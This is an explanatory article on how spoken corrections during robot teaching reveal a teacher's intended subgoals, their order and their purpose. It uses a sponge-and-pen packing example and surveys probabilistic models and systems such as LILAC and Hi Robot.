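# Spoken corrections during robot teaching as evidence of what the teacher intends

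## What is a spoken correction, and what could it be evidence of?

A spoken correction is something a person says while a robot is acting, or just after it fails, to change what it does. Suppose a robot is packing a sponge and a pen into a small plastic bag. It reaches for the pen, and its teacher says "no, the sponge first". The teacher has redirected one movement, but a listener could also use the remark to learn something about how the teacher thinks the job should be done. How much the listener could learn depends on what they want to know.

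The scene resembles one in *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), where people with no background in robotics research corrected a two-armed robot's mistakes by speaking to it as it packed a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a ziploc bag. People also make physical corrections, changing a robot's motion by pushing, pulling or steering it. Much of the evidence on when people correct robots comes from physical corrections. Applying that evidence to speech requires care because a push towards the sponge looks the same whether the teacher means "sponge first" or "forget the pen".

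### What the robot has learned before anyone corrects it

A policy is the learned function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In the packing scene, the policy takes a camera image of the bag, the sponge and the pen, and outputs an arm movement. Policies usually learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. Here, the teacher might steer the robot's arms through the packing. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to reproduce what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation.

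The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the weakness of copying with a car crossing a city. A robot that copies an expert's turns can fail at intersections the expert never visited, but if it infers that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan its own route. To do that, it needs a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour that represents what the person wants. If the task is to put items in a plastic bag, the score might be a point for each item inside and a penalty for tearing the plastic.

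Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and an instruction such as "pack the bag" and output robot movements. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a description of a contest entry, explains that engineers build VLAs by further training a model that already handles images and text. Some robots have a high-level policy that chooses the next step in words ("pick up the sponge") and a low-level policy that turns those words into movement. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts this two-layer design with "flat" VLAs, in which a single model goes straight from instruction to movement. The two-layer design makes it easy to use a spoken correction. In Shi and colleagues' robot, the person's sentence temporarily replaces the one the high-level policy had chosen.

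A subgoal is an intermediate state that the teacher wants the task to reach. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) treats a subgoal as a condition that must hold when a skill finishes. For example, "the sponge is in the bag" is a subgoal. "The gripper is ten centimetres above the table" also comes true during the task, but it is not a subgoal because nobody wants it for its own sake. A task's subgoal structure consists of its subgoals, their boundaries, their order and the purpose of each.

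### Five levels of intent

"No, the sponge first" might tell a listener about any of these:

- the final goal (a bag with both items in it)
- the list of steps (the sponge goes in, the pen goes in)
- the order of the steps
- the purpose of a step (why the sponge should go in at all, or go in early)
- the manner of moving (how fast, by which path, with what grip)

The remark is explicit about order. It also implies that the sponge is one of the items to pack, and "first" suggests that the pen will go in later. It contains nothing about manner or purpose, though several purposes are plausible. Shi and colleagues note that the sponge may need squeezing to fit and that items already in the bag can obstruct later ones. One of their examples of a correction is "use the sponge to open the bag wider". So the teacher might want the sponge in early because it props the bag open, because it will not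 go in past the pen, or because they like to have the pen on top.

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes a case of the same ambiguity. A robot was told to put scissors into a closed drawer. It went for the scissors, and the user told it to open the drawer first. The researchers wanted the robot to remember that it has only one arm, since a person with a free hand could have picked up the scissors and then opened the drawer. In their system, a correction to the plan can therefore express a constraint of the task, a limit of the robot or a preference of the user.

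The levels can overlap. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) watched ten people teach a simulated robot, played by a researcher, to build walls out of blocks. They call the steps of a task a "recipe", a term from a theory of how people collaborate. One teacher went through the recipe block by block and then added that the blocks should form a horizontal line. This requirement is part of the final goal, because it determines what counts as a wall, and it is also a rule for placing every block.

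### Task corrections, motion corrections and other remarks

A task correction is about what to do (which object, step or order). A motion correction is about how to move, such as "a little to the left". Some systems accept only motion corrections. In *RT-H* (2024), the robot first describes its next movement in words, and a person can type or say a different movement to replace it. In *No, to the Right* (2023), a user says "Tilt down a little bit!" while the robot shelves a book.

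*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between What-level instructions, which specify the task, and How-level instructions, which cover everything else that could help, including where to grasp an object and which path to take. It can be hard to tell which level an instruction belongs to. "Hold the pen by the cap" concerns the grip, but a teacher may say it to keep ink off the sponge, in which case it also conveys a purpose. From "A little to the left", the listener usually learns only that the gripper is off target.

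Praise and blame, such as "good" and "that was clumsy", differ from corrections because they rate what the robot did without naming an alternative. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate feedback that evaluates from feedback that instructs or describes, and they count verbal corrections as instruction. In their example, the user of a household robot could express dislike of how it cleaned a table (evaluation), tell it to use another cleaner (instruction), or explain that wooden surfaces of this type always need a special one (description). Unlike the instruction, the explanation also applies to tables the robot has not yet encountered. Metz and colleagues also class corrections as relative, because a correction compares one behaviour with a better one, and as directed at behaviour the person has observed.

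*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) puts the contrast with demonstrations formally. A demonstration is a trajectory that does not depend on any attempt by the robot. A correction starts from a flawed attempt ξ and supplies a change Δξ such that

ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ,

where ≻ means that the person prefers the left-hand side. The definition suits physical corrections best, because a push comes close to being Δξ. With speech, the listener has to work out Δξ from the words, and many different arm movements would count as "the sponge first". The formula also promises only an improvement. The corrected attempt may still be far from what the teacher would most like.

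A bare "stop" indicates that something is wrong, but not what is wrong or what the robot should do instead. Users in Shi and colleagues' study said "stop" and then gave the correction, so the robot received the two as separate signals. A teacher in Ramaraj and colleagues' study requested an action and immediately said "Cancel that", so the learner had to decide how much of the previous exchange to discard.

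Narration is a teacher's spoken description of the steps, given before or during a demonstration rather than in response to a robot's error. Shi and colleagues collected it by having operators name each skill aloud before steering the robot through it. The operators pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction, but at that stage they were mostly correcting their own mistakes.

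Any of these remarks can be mistaken. For example, the teacher may ask for the sponge when it is already in the bag. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), which concerns software agents in text-based environments, treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until the agent's observations support or contradict it. This approach is sensible for a robot too, although a robot can check where the sponge is with a camera much more easily than it can check what the teacher wants.

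### Why demonstrations leave the steps uncertain

Suppose the teacher has already demonstrated the packing once, putting in the sponge and then the pen. In Shi and colleagues' set-up, a recording of such a demonstration contains camera images and joint positions, captured fifty times a second. Without narration, nothing in the recording marks where one step ends and the next begins, so it fits several different divisions into subgoals. There could be two subgoals (sponge in bag, pen in bag), or four if we add the moments when the gripper closes on each item. "Bag propped open" could be another subgoal in the middle, or the final state could be the only one.

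Software can divide a demonstration into segments, but an engineer has to choose the criterion. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning with Vector Quantized Models* (2023) looks for subgoals that are easy for the low-level policy to reach and for a model to generate, and it penalises having many of them. These criteria make sense for control but have no connection to what the demonstrator had in mind. *Learn2Decompose* (2024) comes closer to capturing intent by searching for partial states that recur in the same order in at least 90% of demonstrations. But a teacher who always picks up the sponge first out of habit would produce the same pattern as one who insists on that order.

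The right list of steps also depends on the scene. Putting a bowl in the top drawer takes two steps if the drawer is open and three if it is closed (*Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, 2026).

A teacher's reasons are as hard to recover as the steps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that several reward functions are typically consistent with the same policy. So even if we knew what the teacher would do in every situation the environment allows, we might still not know why.

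People are still fairly good at this kind of inference. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, showed 29 adults the paths of workers collecting items in a simulated warehouse. Each job had one or more hidden lists of required items, but workers could also pick up extras that added no steps to the route, so an item they collected wasn't necessarily required. After seeing eight paths for a job, participants inferred the lists. A detour was stronger evidence that an item was required, since an efficient worker has no reason to walk further for an optional one. The inferences of a statistical model that assumed roughly efficient workers, and a few lists shared across many paths, had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' answers. The correlation was 0.64 for a version that interpreted each path separately.

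So several demonstrations, together with an assumption that the teacher acts efficiently, can rule out many of the possible cuts. They help less when the alternatives take the same effort. If the sponge and the pen lie side by side, taking either one first is equally quick, so there is no detour to show that the order mattered. If the teacher had reached over the pen to get the sponge, that would be better evidence. Interrupting a robot also takes some effort, so a correction may be informative for the same reason a detour is.

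### A test for revealed intent

A signal reveals subgoal structure if a listener can use it to predict what the teacher would accept in a new situation. Nakahashi and colleagues used a similar test in their second experiment, which was simulated. A helper watched earlier jobs, inferred the lists, and then fetched an item for a worker who was partway through a new job. After observing only a few paths, the helper assisted the worker almost as well as if it had known the true lists.

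For the packing scene, the test turns on why the teacher wanted the sponge first:

| Teacher's reason | Someone else holds the bag open | A roomy box replaces the bag |
|---|---|---|
| The sponge props the bag open | Either order | Either order |
| The sponge will not fit past the pen | Sponge first | Either order |
| The pen should end up on top | Sponge first | Sponge first |

"No, the sponge first" tells the listener how to pack the same bag tomorrow, but not why the sponge goes first. Adding "it holds the bag open" supplies the purpose. A correction can therefore pass the test for order and fail the one for purpose. Either result should be compared with what the listener would have predicted without the correction. A robot controlled by a general-purpose language model may be able to infer the purpose from general knowledge about sponges and bags, in which case the right answer should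 not be credited to the teacher's remark. Such controllers already exist in simulation, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes an agent built on GPT-6 Astra that was given 14 tasks.

Most experiments report the success rate on the task that people corrected, which is easier to measure but is weaker evidence. If "move to the left" gets the gripper onto the sponge, the robot packs more bags, but it may have learned nothing about why the sponge goes in the bag.

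Park and colleagues show that a robot's success at a task can be a poor measure of whether it follows instructions. They took 390 failed attempts by three general VLAs in simulation and reran each one with a written correction generated by another model, with the same correction reversed, and with no correction but a new random seed. The runs with a new seed succeeded 28.2% of the time, those with the correction 12.8%, and those with the reversed correction 11.8%. The corrected runs kept the seed that had already failed, which may partly explain why they succeeded less often than the new-seed runs, but not why the correction did barely better than its reverse.

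After further training on descriptions of each segment of movement, the robots moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of cases, compared with roughly 53% for robots without that training. Their success rates, however, did not consistently rise. Park and colleagues then built tasks in which the instruction contains information the camera cannot supply. In one, a transparent barrier blocks one side of a carrot, and only the instruction specifies which side is open. Some robots still completed the task, but in every successful run the gripper had passed over the barrier.

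## Why might a correction say more than an instruction given in advance?

Someone correcting a listener has already seen the mistake and can choose words that address it, while someone giving an instruction in advance has to guess what the listener might get wrong. Research on human conversation describes this advantage in detail, and probability theory can be used to measure it.

### Third position repair

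In third position repair, a speaker says something, the listener's response shows that they have misunderstood it, and the speaker corrects them. The sociologist Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, found examples in recordings of phone calls, radio phone-ins, group therapy sessions and people at work. In one recording, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing some out, and she tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. He then starts again with the roads.

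Her question could have been about either shelters or roads, and she may not have noticed this until he answered. His answer showed which reading he had picked, so she could name it and rule it out. According to Schegloff, these repairs draw on four components, which almost always come in the same order, though speakers often leave some out. The speaker opens with "no" or something similar, accepts any apology or excuse the listener has just made, rejects the misreading ("I don't mean X"), and then makes the repair itself, often starting with "I mean". The repair can repeat the original more clearly, rephrase it, contrast it with the misreading, add specifics or explain.

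In the first turn of the packing scene, the teacher says "pack the bag." In the second, the robot reaches for the pen, and in the third, the teacher says "no, the sponge first." The teacher leaves out the rejection ("I don't mean the pen first"), so the robot has to work out what it got wrong from its own action.

Speakers can also head off a misreading. One woman in the recordings says that the top of her son's convertible was "ripped off" and immediately adds that somebody helped themselves, in case her ex-husband thinks it merely tore. An instruction given in advance can therefore be as precise as a correction if the speaker foresees the problem. Schegloff thinks that people deal with the vast majority of misunderstandings almost at once, either in this way or because the listener asks. Third position repair corrects those that the speaker did not foresee and the listener did not notice.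 If robot teaching works similarly, many corrections will concern things that the teacher would have left out of an instruction, not realizing that anyone could get them wrong.

Correcting a robot is not exactly like repair in conversation, a term Schegloff uses only for trouble in producing and understanding talk. A robot could understand "pack the bag" perfectly and still reach for the pen, because the instruction did not specify which item to pack first. "The sponge first" then adds a requirement, whereas the press officer was clarifying what she had already asked. But in both cases the speaker has seen what the listener did and can respond to it.

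### The argument in probabilities

Suppose a robot is unsure which plan its teacher has in mind. It has done something, and the teacher has said something in response. Bayes' rule gives

P(plan | sentence, behaviour) ∝ P(sentence | plan, behaviour) × P(plan).

The left-hand side is the probability of each plan after the robot hears the sentence. On the right, P(plan) is the probability of that plan beforehand, and the other term is the probability that a teacher with that plan would say this sentence on seeing this behaviour. The robot's own behaviour does not change P(plan) by itself, because the robot acted without knowing the plan. A sentence is more informative the more teachers with different plans would differ in how often they say it.

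In this example, plan A requires the sponge to go in first, and plan B has no required order. Both plans start out equally likely. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| What the teacher says | Probability under A | Probability under B | Chance of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: "Put both in the bag" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Before: "Put in the sponge, then the pen" | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
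| Before: "The sponge has to go in first" | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| After the robot reaches for the pen: "No, the sponge first" | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The robot learns nothing about order from the instruction "Put both in the bag", because both kinds of teacher are equally likely to say it. The correction is twenty times as likely under A as under B, so the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.95.

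The instruction "Put in the sponge, then the pen" is weak evidence that the teacher cares about the order, because anyone who mentions two objects has to mention one of them first. A correction is stronger evidence, because a teacher who doesn't care about the order has much less reason to interrupt the robot over it.

The instruction "The sponge has to go in first" is exactly as informative as the correction. But in this example, teachers with plan A give that instruction only a fifth of the time, whereas they correct the robot three-fifths of the time. The advantage of a correction may therefore come less from its wording than from the robot's mistake, which prompts the teacher to mention something they would otherwise have left unsaid.

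The result depends heavily on the 0.03 chance that a teacher with no order in mind would say "no, the sponge first." Such a teacher might say it because the robot is struggling to pick up the pen. If that chance were 0.30, the chance of A would rise only to 0.67.

The formula also explains why a correction can reveal the order of steps without revealing their purpose. Teachers with different reasons for wanting the sponge in first would say "no, the sponge first" about equally often, so the correction does not help the robot infer which reason the teacher has.

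### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this reasoning to many kinds of feedback. They treat each piece of feedback as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, and the robot works out which reward functions would make that choice a good one. Let c be the option the person chose, C the set of options, r the reward function, and ψ a "grounding function" that translates an option into robot behaviour. Then

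P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β represents how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best.

The grounding function is necessary because a reward function scores what the robot does, so a person's sentence or button press must first be translated into robot behavior. With an off switch, for example, pressing it translates into the robot stopping where it is, and leaving it alone translates into the robot carrying on. If the person presses it, the robot learns that stopping was probably better than what it was about to do.

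Jeon and colleagues use "corrections" to mean physical ones. The person's options are all the pushes they could have given at that moment, and the grounding function smoothly bends the robot's planned path to fit the push. They model language separately, as a choice among sentences, and map each sentence to all the trajectories consistent with it. Their example is "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still would comply, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have told it to. By considering what the person could have said, the robot can rule out readings that the words alone permit.

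Modeling a spoken correction requires parts of both models. The teacher can say a sentence or say nothing, but the behavior a sentence calls for depends on what the robot was doing. If the robot is holding the pen, "the sponge first" means putting the pen down, packing the sponge and then carrying on.

The set of options also limits what a choice can reveal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot crossing a room with a rug in it. A demonstration is evidence about both the rug and the destination, because the person could have demonstrated a path that ended somewhere else. A push is evidence only about the rug, because every available push leaves the destination unchanged. The same should hold for speech, although their example covers only pushes. If every sentence the teacher was considering leads to a bag with both items in it, choosing "the sponge first" is no evidence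 that the pen belongs in the bag.

Nobody observes the options a person considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing them wrongly can lead to worse inferences. This is a bigger problem for speech than for an off switch with two positions. A teacher watching a robot crush a pen might blurt out the first short sentence that would make it stop. If the robot assumes the teacher carefully weighed a dozen alternatives, it will infer far too much from the wording.

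They also used simulations to test demonstrations against comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward function, and comparisons became the best choice later, for fine-tuning. The simulations did not include corrections, but a correction also ranks one behaviour above another, so it too may be most useful once the robot roughly understands the task.

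### What "no" denies

To use the probability model, the robot needs the possible meanings of a sentence, which can be hard to determine for a correction. Linguists who study discourse coherence assume that each utterance connects to something before it, and that the type of connection adds to the meaning. *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2020) gives the example of someone saying that Mary ate the last sandwich and hearing "No, it was Tom" in reply. The reply denies that Mary ate it without denying that somebody did.

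They extend this to corrections of physical actions. In their simulation, a learner builds towers from coloured blocks without knowing all the rules or any of the colour words. When it makes a move that it would have to undo, a simulated teacher responds with a sentence such as "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks". This could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. Writing M(u) for the set of rules that a sentence u could express, they define a correction of an action a as

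Corr(a, u) ↔ ⋁ (r ∈ G ∧ V(r, a)), for the rules r in M(u).

An utterance u corrects an action a exactly when a has violated at least one rule that u could express and that is part of the goal G. If the learner can already recognise red and blue, it can work out which rule the teacher meant by looking at the block it has just placed, and if it already knows the rule, it can work out the colours. If it knows neither, it asks whether a particular block is red, and from either answer it can work out both the rule and the colours.

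Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, consider how a robot should move. In their main example, a robot wiping a table hears "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly". The "no" means only that the robot wiped in the wrong manner, since the correction would make no sense if it hadn't wiped almonds. So the robot can infer that the stuff on the table is almonds, that its wiping was not both gentle and slow, and that almonds require both.

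When a teacher interrupts a robot to say that almonds should be wiped "gently and slowly", the robot gets an example of a movement that falls short of that description. If it has never heard the word "almonds", it also gets its first example of them. The same words spoken in advance would have supplied the rule but neither example. This gives correction an advantage over instruction when a robot is still learning what its teacher's words mean. The advantage is smaller for a robot built on a large language model, which will already recognize the word "almonds" but may still need to learn how gently this teacher wants them wiped.

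Teachers often give only a partial correction, such as "No, do it quickly", which omits the feature of the situation that calls for speed. In the experiments, coloured shapes stood in for the substances on the table, and curves stood in for the wiping movements. If the shape is a red square, the rule could be about red things, squares or only red squares, and the learner counts the correction as evidence for all three. If it later acts slowly on a red circle and the teacher says "yes", that counts against the rule about red things but not against the other two. "No, the sponge first" is similarly ambiguous, since the teacher might mean this bag, any bag or any container that a sponge has to be squeezed into.

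The researchers ran each learner through five trials of 100 situations and counted how often the teacher had to correct it. In one experiment the teacher always stated the full rule, while in the other the teacher stated half of the rules only partially.

| Learner | Corrections, full rules | Corrections, half partial |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 16 | 31 |
| Learns only that it was right or wrong | 10 | 16 |
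| Uses the wording, but ignores "yes" | 7 | 13 |
| Uses the wording, but not as evidence of what an adverb excludes | 10 | 22 |
| Uses everything | 5 | 11 |

The learner that acts at random never learns, so its rise from 16 to 31 suggests that the tasks in the second experiment were harder. That makes it hard to tell how much partial wording adds to the mistakes. Compared with learning only from "yes" and "no", using the content of the corrections cut mistakes by half in one experiment and by about a third in the other. Without learning what "gently" rules out, the learner did no better than the one that ignored the wording, and in the second experiment it did worse.

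These results show that the words after "no" are useful, but not that a correction is more useful than an instruction given in advance, because none of the learners received such instructions. Another limitation is that the simulated teacher never made a mistake.

Some evidence suggests that a sentence conveys more when it responds to a specific confusion. Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2023), in *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic*, studied a simulated learner that mixes up brandy glasses and burgundy glasses. It asks how they differ, and the teacher replies that brandy glasses have short stems. On its own, this sentence describes only brandy glasses, but as an answer to the learner's question it also implies that burgundy glasses do not have short stems and, less firmly, that the two are otherwise alike. Learners that used these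 implications needed less data. Similarly, a correction such as "the sponge first" may imply that the rest of the robot's plan is fine. The robot should treat this as tentative, since the teacher may not have got to the next problem yet.

### When the teacher misreads the robot

This assumes that the teacher saw the error, understood it and chose words to fix it. In human conversation, according to Schegloff, a speaker can make a third position repair only if they understand the response well enough to see that it rests on a misunderstanding, and which one. People usually manage this, but one of his recordings shows a speaker who doesn't.

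In the late 1960s, a man rang a radio phone-in and claimed that American troops were "there" under the United Nations. He meant Korea, but the host thought he meant Vietnam, and so corrected a belief the caller did not hold. The host told him he was wrong and should check his facts, and by the end of the call they were nearly shouting. They discovered the mix-up only because the man rang back with an almanac.

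The same could happen with a robot. Suppose it is reaching over the pen to get the sponge, and the teacher thinks it is going for the pen and says "no, the sponge first". The sponge should still come first, but a robot that reasons as in the almond example will conclude that the object it was reaching for is not a sponge. The inferences that make a correction more informative than an instruction fail when the teacher has misjudged what the robot was doing. People have had a lifetime of practice at diagnosing each other's misunderstandings, but most have had very little with robots.

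Appelgren and Lascarides (2021), in *Symbol Grounding and Task Learning from Imperfect Corrections*, tested how much such errors matter by having simulated teachers sometimes make them in the tower-building task. Each learner built 50 towers under each of 50 sets of rules. Some teachers overlooked only the subtler mistakes, where the tower looks fine but a block left on the table can no longer be added without breaking a rule. Their learners made more mistakes overall than learners with a perfect teacher, but by the end both groups were making mistakes at about the same rate.

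Other teachers missed obvious mistakes or corrected moves that were fine, each with a probability of up to 25%. A learner that assumed these teachers were always right did much worse, and in some runs it failed to learn the task. The researchers then built a learner that distinguished whether the teacher gave a correction from whether the correction applied to its latest move. It made far fewer mistakes and rarely failed badly. However, the researchers had given it the teacher's true error rate, which a robot in someone's kitchen would have to estimate.

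In the two-plan calculation, a careless teacher is more likely than a careful one to say "no, the sponge first" under plan B. The robot should still update towards plan A, but by less.

### Steps that nobody corrects

Even a precise correction covers only what the robot got wrong. Suppose the teacher requires the sponge to go in first, and the robot happens to reach for it first because it is closer. The teacher then has nothing to correct, and plans A and B remain equally likely unless the robot treats silence as approval, which has its own risks. The next day the pen is closer, so the robot reaches for that first. A robot that chose the order by tossing a coin would go uncorrected through three packings one time in eight.

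Narration does not depend on the robot's mistakes. A teacher who describes the whole job can mention steps the robot would have got right by luck and explain what each step is for. This advantage grows as robots improve, because a robot that rarely errs receives few corrections and may learn very little from them about why its usual behaviour is acceptable.

But narration covers only what the teacher thinks to include, and a teacher who has packed many bags may not think of "sponge first" as a step. Appelgren and Lascarides make this point about instructions in general. Teachers who give guidance before the robot acts have to remember everything relevant without having seen it try. They may forget a requirement, or the requirements may change later.

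A robot that has heard a teacher's narration and can follow it will go wrong mainly where the teacher left something out or the robot misunderstood. Corrections will therefore tend to fill the gaps in the narration. If the robot has heard no narration, many corrections will cover things the teacher could easily have mentioned at the start.

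## How can a spoken correction change what the robot is doing?

A spoken correction, however well phrased, has an effect only if it changes some part of the program that is moving the robot. The choice of part limits what a correction can express. This table shows roughly what two corrections from the packing scene would become at five possible entry points.

| Where the sentence enters | "No, the sponge first" | "A little to the left" |
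|---|---|---|
| The cost that a motion planner minimises | A temporary goal at the sponge | A temporary goal further left |
| The controls that a person shares with the robot | The joystick now steers the arm towards the sponge | The joystick now moves the arm left and right |
| The step that a high-level policy chooses | "Pick up the sponge" | "Move the arm to the left" |
| The instruction that a low-level policy follows | "Put the sponge in the bag, then the pen" | Probably nothing useful, unless training covered such phrases |
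| The movement commands themselves | Nothing, since no fixed push means "sponge" | A small push to the left |

### A new cost for the planner

Many robot arms move under the control of a motion planner, a program that searches for the movement with the lowest total cost. A cost is a reward function with the sign flipped, so lower is better. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, worked with a planner whose cost had two parts:

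C = C_task + C_base

The first is the distance to the target, and the second penalises collisions and awkward joint positions. The planner only searches for improvements close to its current motion, so it can get stuck. If a bottle stands between the gripper and the target, every way round it may begin by moving away from the target, in which case the gripper stays where it is.

A correction adds a third term, C_language. A neural network takes the sentence, an overhead picture and the gripper's position, and outputs a map that assigns a cost to every position in the picture. It also outputs a mask that marks where the map applies. If the mask covers everything, the system treats the sentence as a constraint, such as "stay away from the bottle" or "go slower", and keeps it for the rest of the task. If the mask picks out a path, the system treats the sentence as an intermediate goal, such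 as "go to the left of the bottle", and switches off the original target until the gripper has nearly reached that goal.

The researchers built 100 simulated scenes, each containing two of four household products. The planner failed in 6.4% of its attempts, and the researchers kept those failures as hard cases. One correction got the gripper to the target in 81% of the hard cases, and allowing a second raised this to 93%. Over all cases, success rose from 94% to 98% with one correction and 99% with two.

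They also withheld the target's coordinates and instead described the goal in words at the start. Success fell to 65% overall and 29% on the hard cases. This isn't a fair comparison between correcting and instructing, because in the correction runs the planner also had the exact coordinates, so the sentence only had to get it past an obstacle.

When the system received only words, its success depended heavily on the type of instruction. Plain directions and changes of speed always worked, and "stay away" worked 95% of the time. Instructions to go "above" an object worked 77% of the time, "left of" 45% and "behind" 20%. With two identical objects in view, the network drew a path to each.

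In one of Sharma and colleagues' demonstrations, the correction leaves out its purpose. An arm carrying an object to a mug passes dangerously close to some glass containers. A person tells it to "go through the bottom of spam", meaning the side of a can of Spam, and the new path clears the glass. The robot now has a place to pass through, but its cost function contains nothing about glass being fragile. If someone moved the containers to the other side of the can, the same correction could send the arm into them. "Stay away from the glass" would have conveyed more of the person's reason, and the system would have kept it as a constraint.

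Later work has made such constraints stricter. According to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), Santos and colleagues (2025) use language feedback to update safety constraints while the robot is moving, and a controller then keeps the robot within the new bounds.

### A new meaning for the joystick

The system in *No, to the Right*, called LILAC, leaves the person in charge of the movement. It builds on research into assistive arms, which people with limited mobility might steer with a joystick on a wheelchair. The joystick has two axes, but a robot's hand can move in three directions and rotate in three more. LILAC uses the latest sentence to decide what the two axes do:

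a = B(s, u) · z

Here z is the position of the joystick, a is the resulting movement of the hand, and B is a six-by-two grid of numbers that a neural network computes from the current state s and the sentence u. After the user says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the joystick down brings the hand to the book. If the book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the user says "tilt down a little bit", and pushing left now rotates the hand. When the angle is right, the user presses a button to drop the correction and restore the previous controls.

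Some corrections depend on the scene ("towards the blue marker"), while others do not ("to the left"). The researchers used GPT-3, a language model, to tell them apart. LILAC then ignored where the objects were for corrections like "to the left", so a single recording of such a correction could be used in any scene. This kept the training data down to 50 full demonstrations and a set of corrections that took under two hours to record. The researchers recorded the corrections by replaying demonstrations and interrupting them at random points, so the recordings did not start from the robot's own mistakes.

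Twelve university students then each tried three of five desk tasks, such as shelving a book with a few millimetres to spare, or watering a plant with marbles in place of water. They used three systems that had learned from the same data: LILAC, an earlier shared-control system that accepted only an opening instruction, and a robot that acted alone after the instruction. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage. Its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant for grasping the object, carrying it and finishing the task, but not for reaching the object. Participants also rated it significantly higher on six of seven questions, including ease of use.

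These results are good evidence that corrections help people control an arm, but weaker evidence that the robot learned what those people wanted, because the person supplied both the sentence and the movement. Some participants did most of the task in correction mode, moving one axis at a time, and so used the system as an ordinary remote control. LILAC also interpreted each sentence by itself, so it could not interpret "undo that" or "no, the other way". A system that discards earlier turns will have difficulty with the corrections that most resemble repair in human conversation.

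### A new step from the high-level policy

In both systems, the person had to phrase the correction as a movement, a place or a limit. But someone who sees a robot carrying a bowl to the rubbish bin may just say "that's not trash", which doesn't name the bowl or specify an action or destination.

Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, built a two-layer robot that can act on such a remark:

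1. A microphone picks up the remark, and speech recognition software turns it into text.
2. The high-level policy, which normally chooses a step every second, runs immediately. It receives the camera images along with what the user has said.
3. It outputs the next step in words, in this case to put the bowl back down. It can also produce a spoken reply.
4. The low-level policy, a VLA called π0, turns the step into movement. It never receives the remark itself.

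The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* replaced its next step with the person's sentence. Hi Robot has to work out the next step from both the person's words and the images, because a word like "that" may refer to whatever is in the gripper. Once the robot has dealt with the interruption, the user can signal it to return to the original request.

To learn this, the high-level policy needed many examples of remarks paired with the right next step. The researchers generated these from recordings of operators steering the robots through whole tasks. They split the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds, with labels such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". They gave a large vision-language model the images, the label and the labels of the preceding skills, and prompted it to write something a person might have said to lead to that skill. For the lettuce, it might write "Can you add some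 lettuce for me?" They requested several types of remark, including orders not to do something and corrections that depend on how far the task has got.

A language model generated the corrections in the training data as plausible remarks leading up to steps that an operator had already taken for other reasons. None came from a person objecting to a robot's mistake. The policy learned which steps go with these remarks, and it may do worse with a teacher whose corrections are unlike them.

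The researchers tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who did not know which method was running scored instruction accuracy (the share of chosen steps that fit both the user's request and the scene) and task progress (the share of objects that ended up where they should). Physical Intelligence, which developed the system, reported the averages in *Teaching Robots to Listen and Think Harder* (2025).

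| What chose the next step | Instruction accuracy | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| No separate layer (π0 alone) | 36 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 64 |
| Hi Robot's high-level policy | 76 | 81 |
| A human expert | 100 | 89 |

The single-layer policy did not react to remarks made during the task. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, tended to give instructions that did not fit the situation once the robot was handling objects. It told the robot to pick up new objects while the gripper was full, and once to "pick up bermuda triangle". It had been given a list of common skills to choose from but had not been trained on the robot's data. It is also an old model, so its score is weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

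Two further comparisons showed that Hi Robot needed both the invented remarks in its training data and the separate high-level layer. Without the remarks, the high-level policy chose steps that suited the picture but ignored comments such as "this is not trash". A single-layer policy trained with the remarks often went back to clearing everything off the table.

On the table-clearing task, π0 alone scored 61 for progress but only 36 for accuracy. By default it clears everything, which is bound to put some objects in the right place whatever the user asked for. Accuracy is therefore the better measure of whether the robot followed what the person said. But both scores combine opening requests ("can you clean up only the trash") with remarks made partway through, so they do not isolate the effect of corrections.

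Progress reached only 89 even when a human expert chose every step. The low-level policy sometimes failed to carry out a suitable step, and a teacher watching the robot could easily mistake this failure for a misunderstanding.

### Undoing the wrong task first

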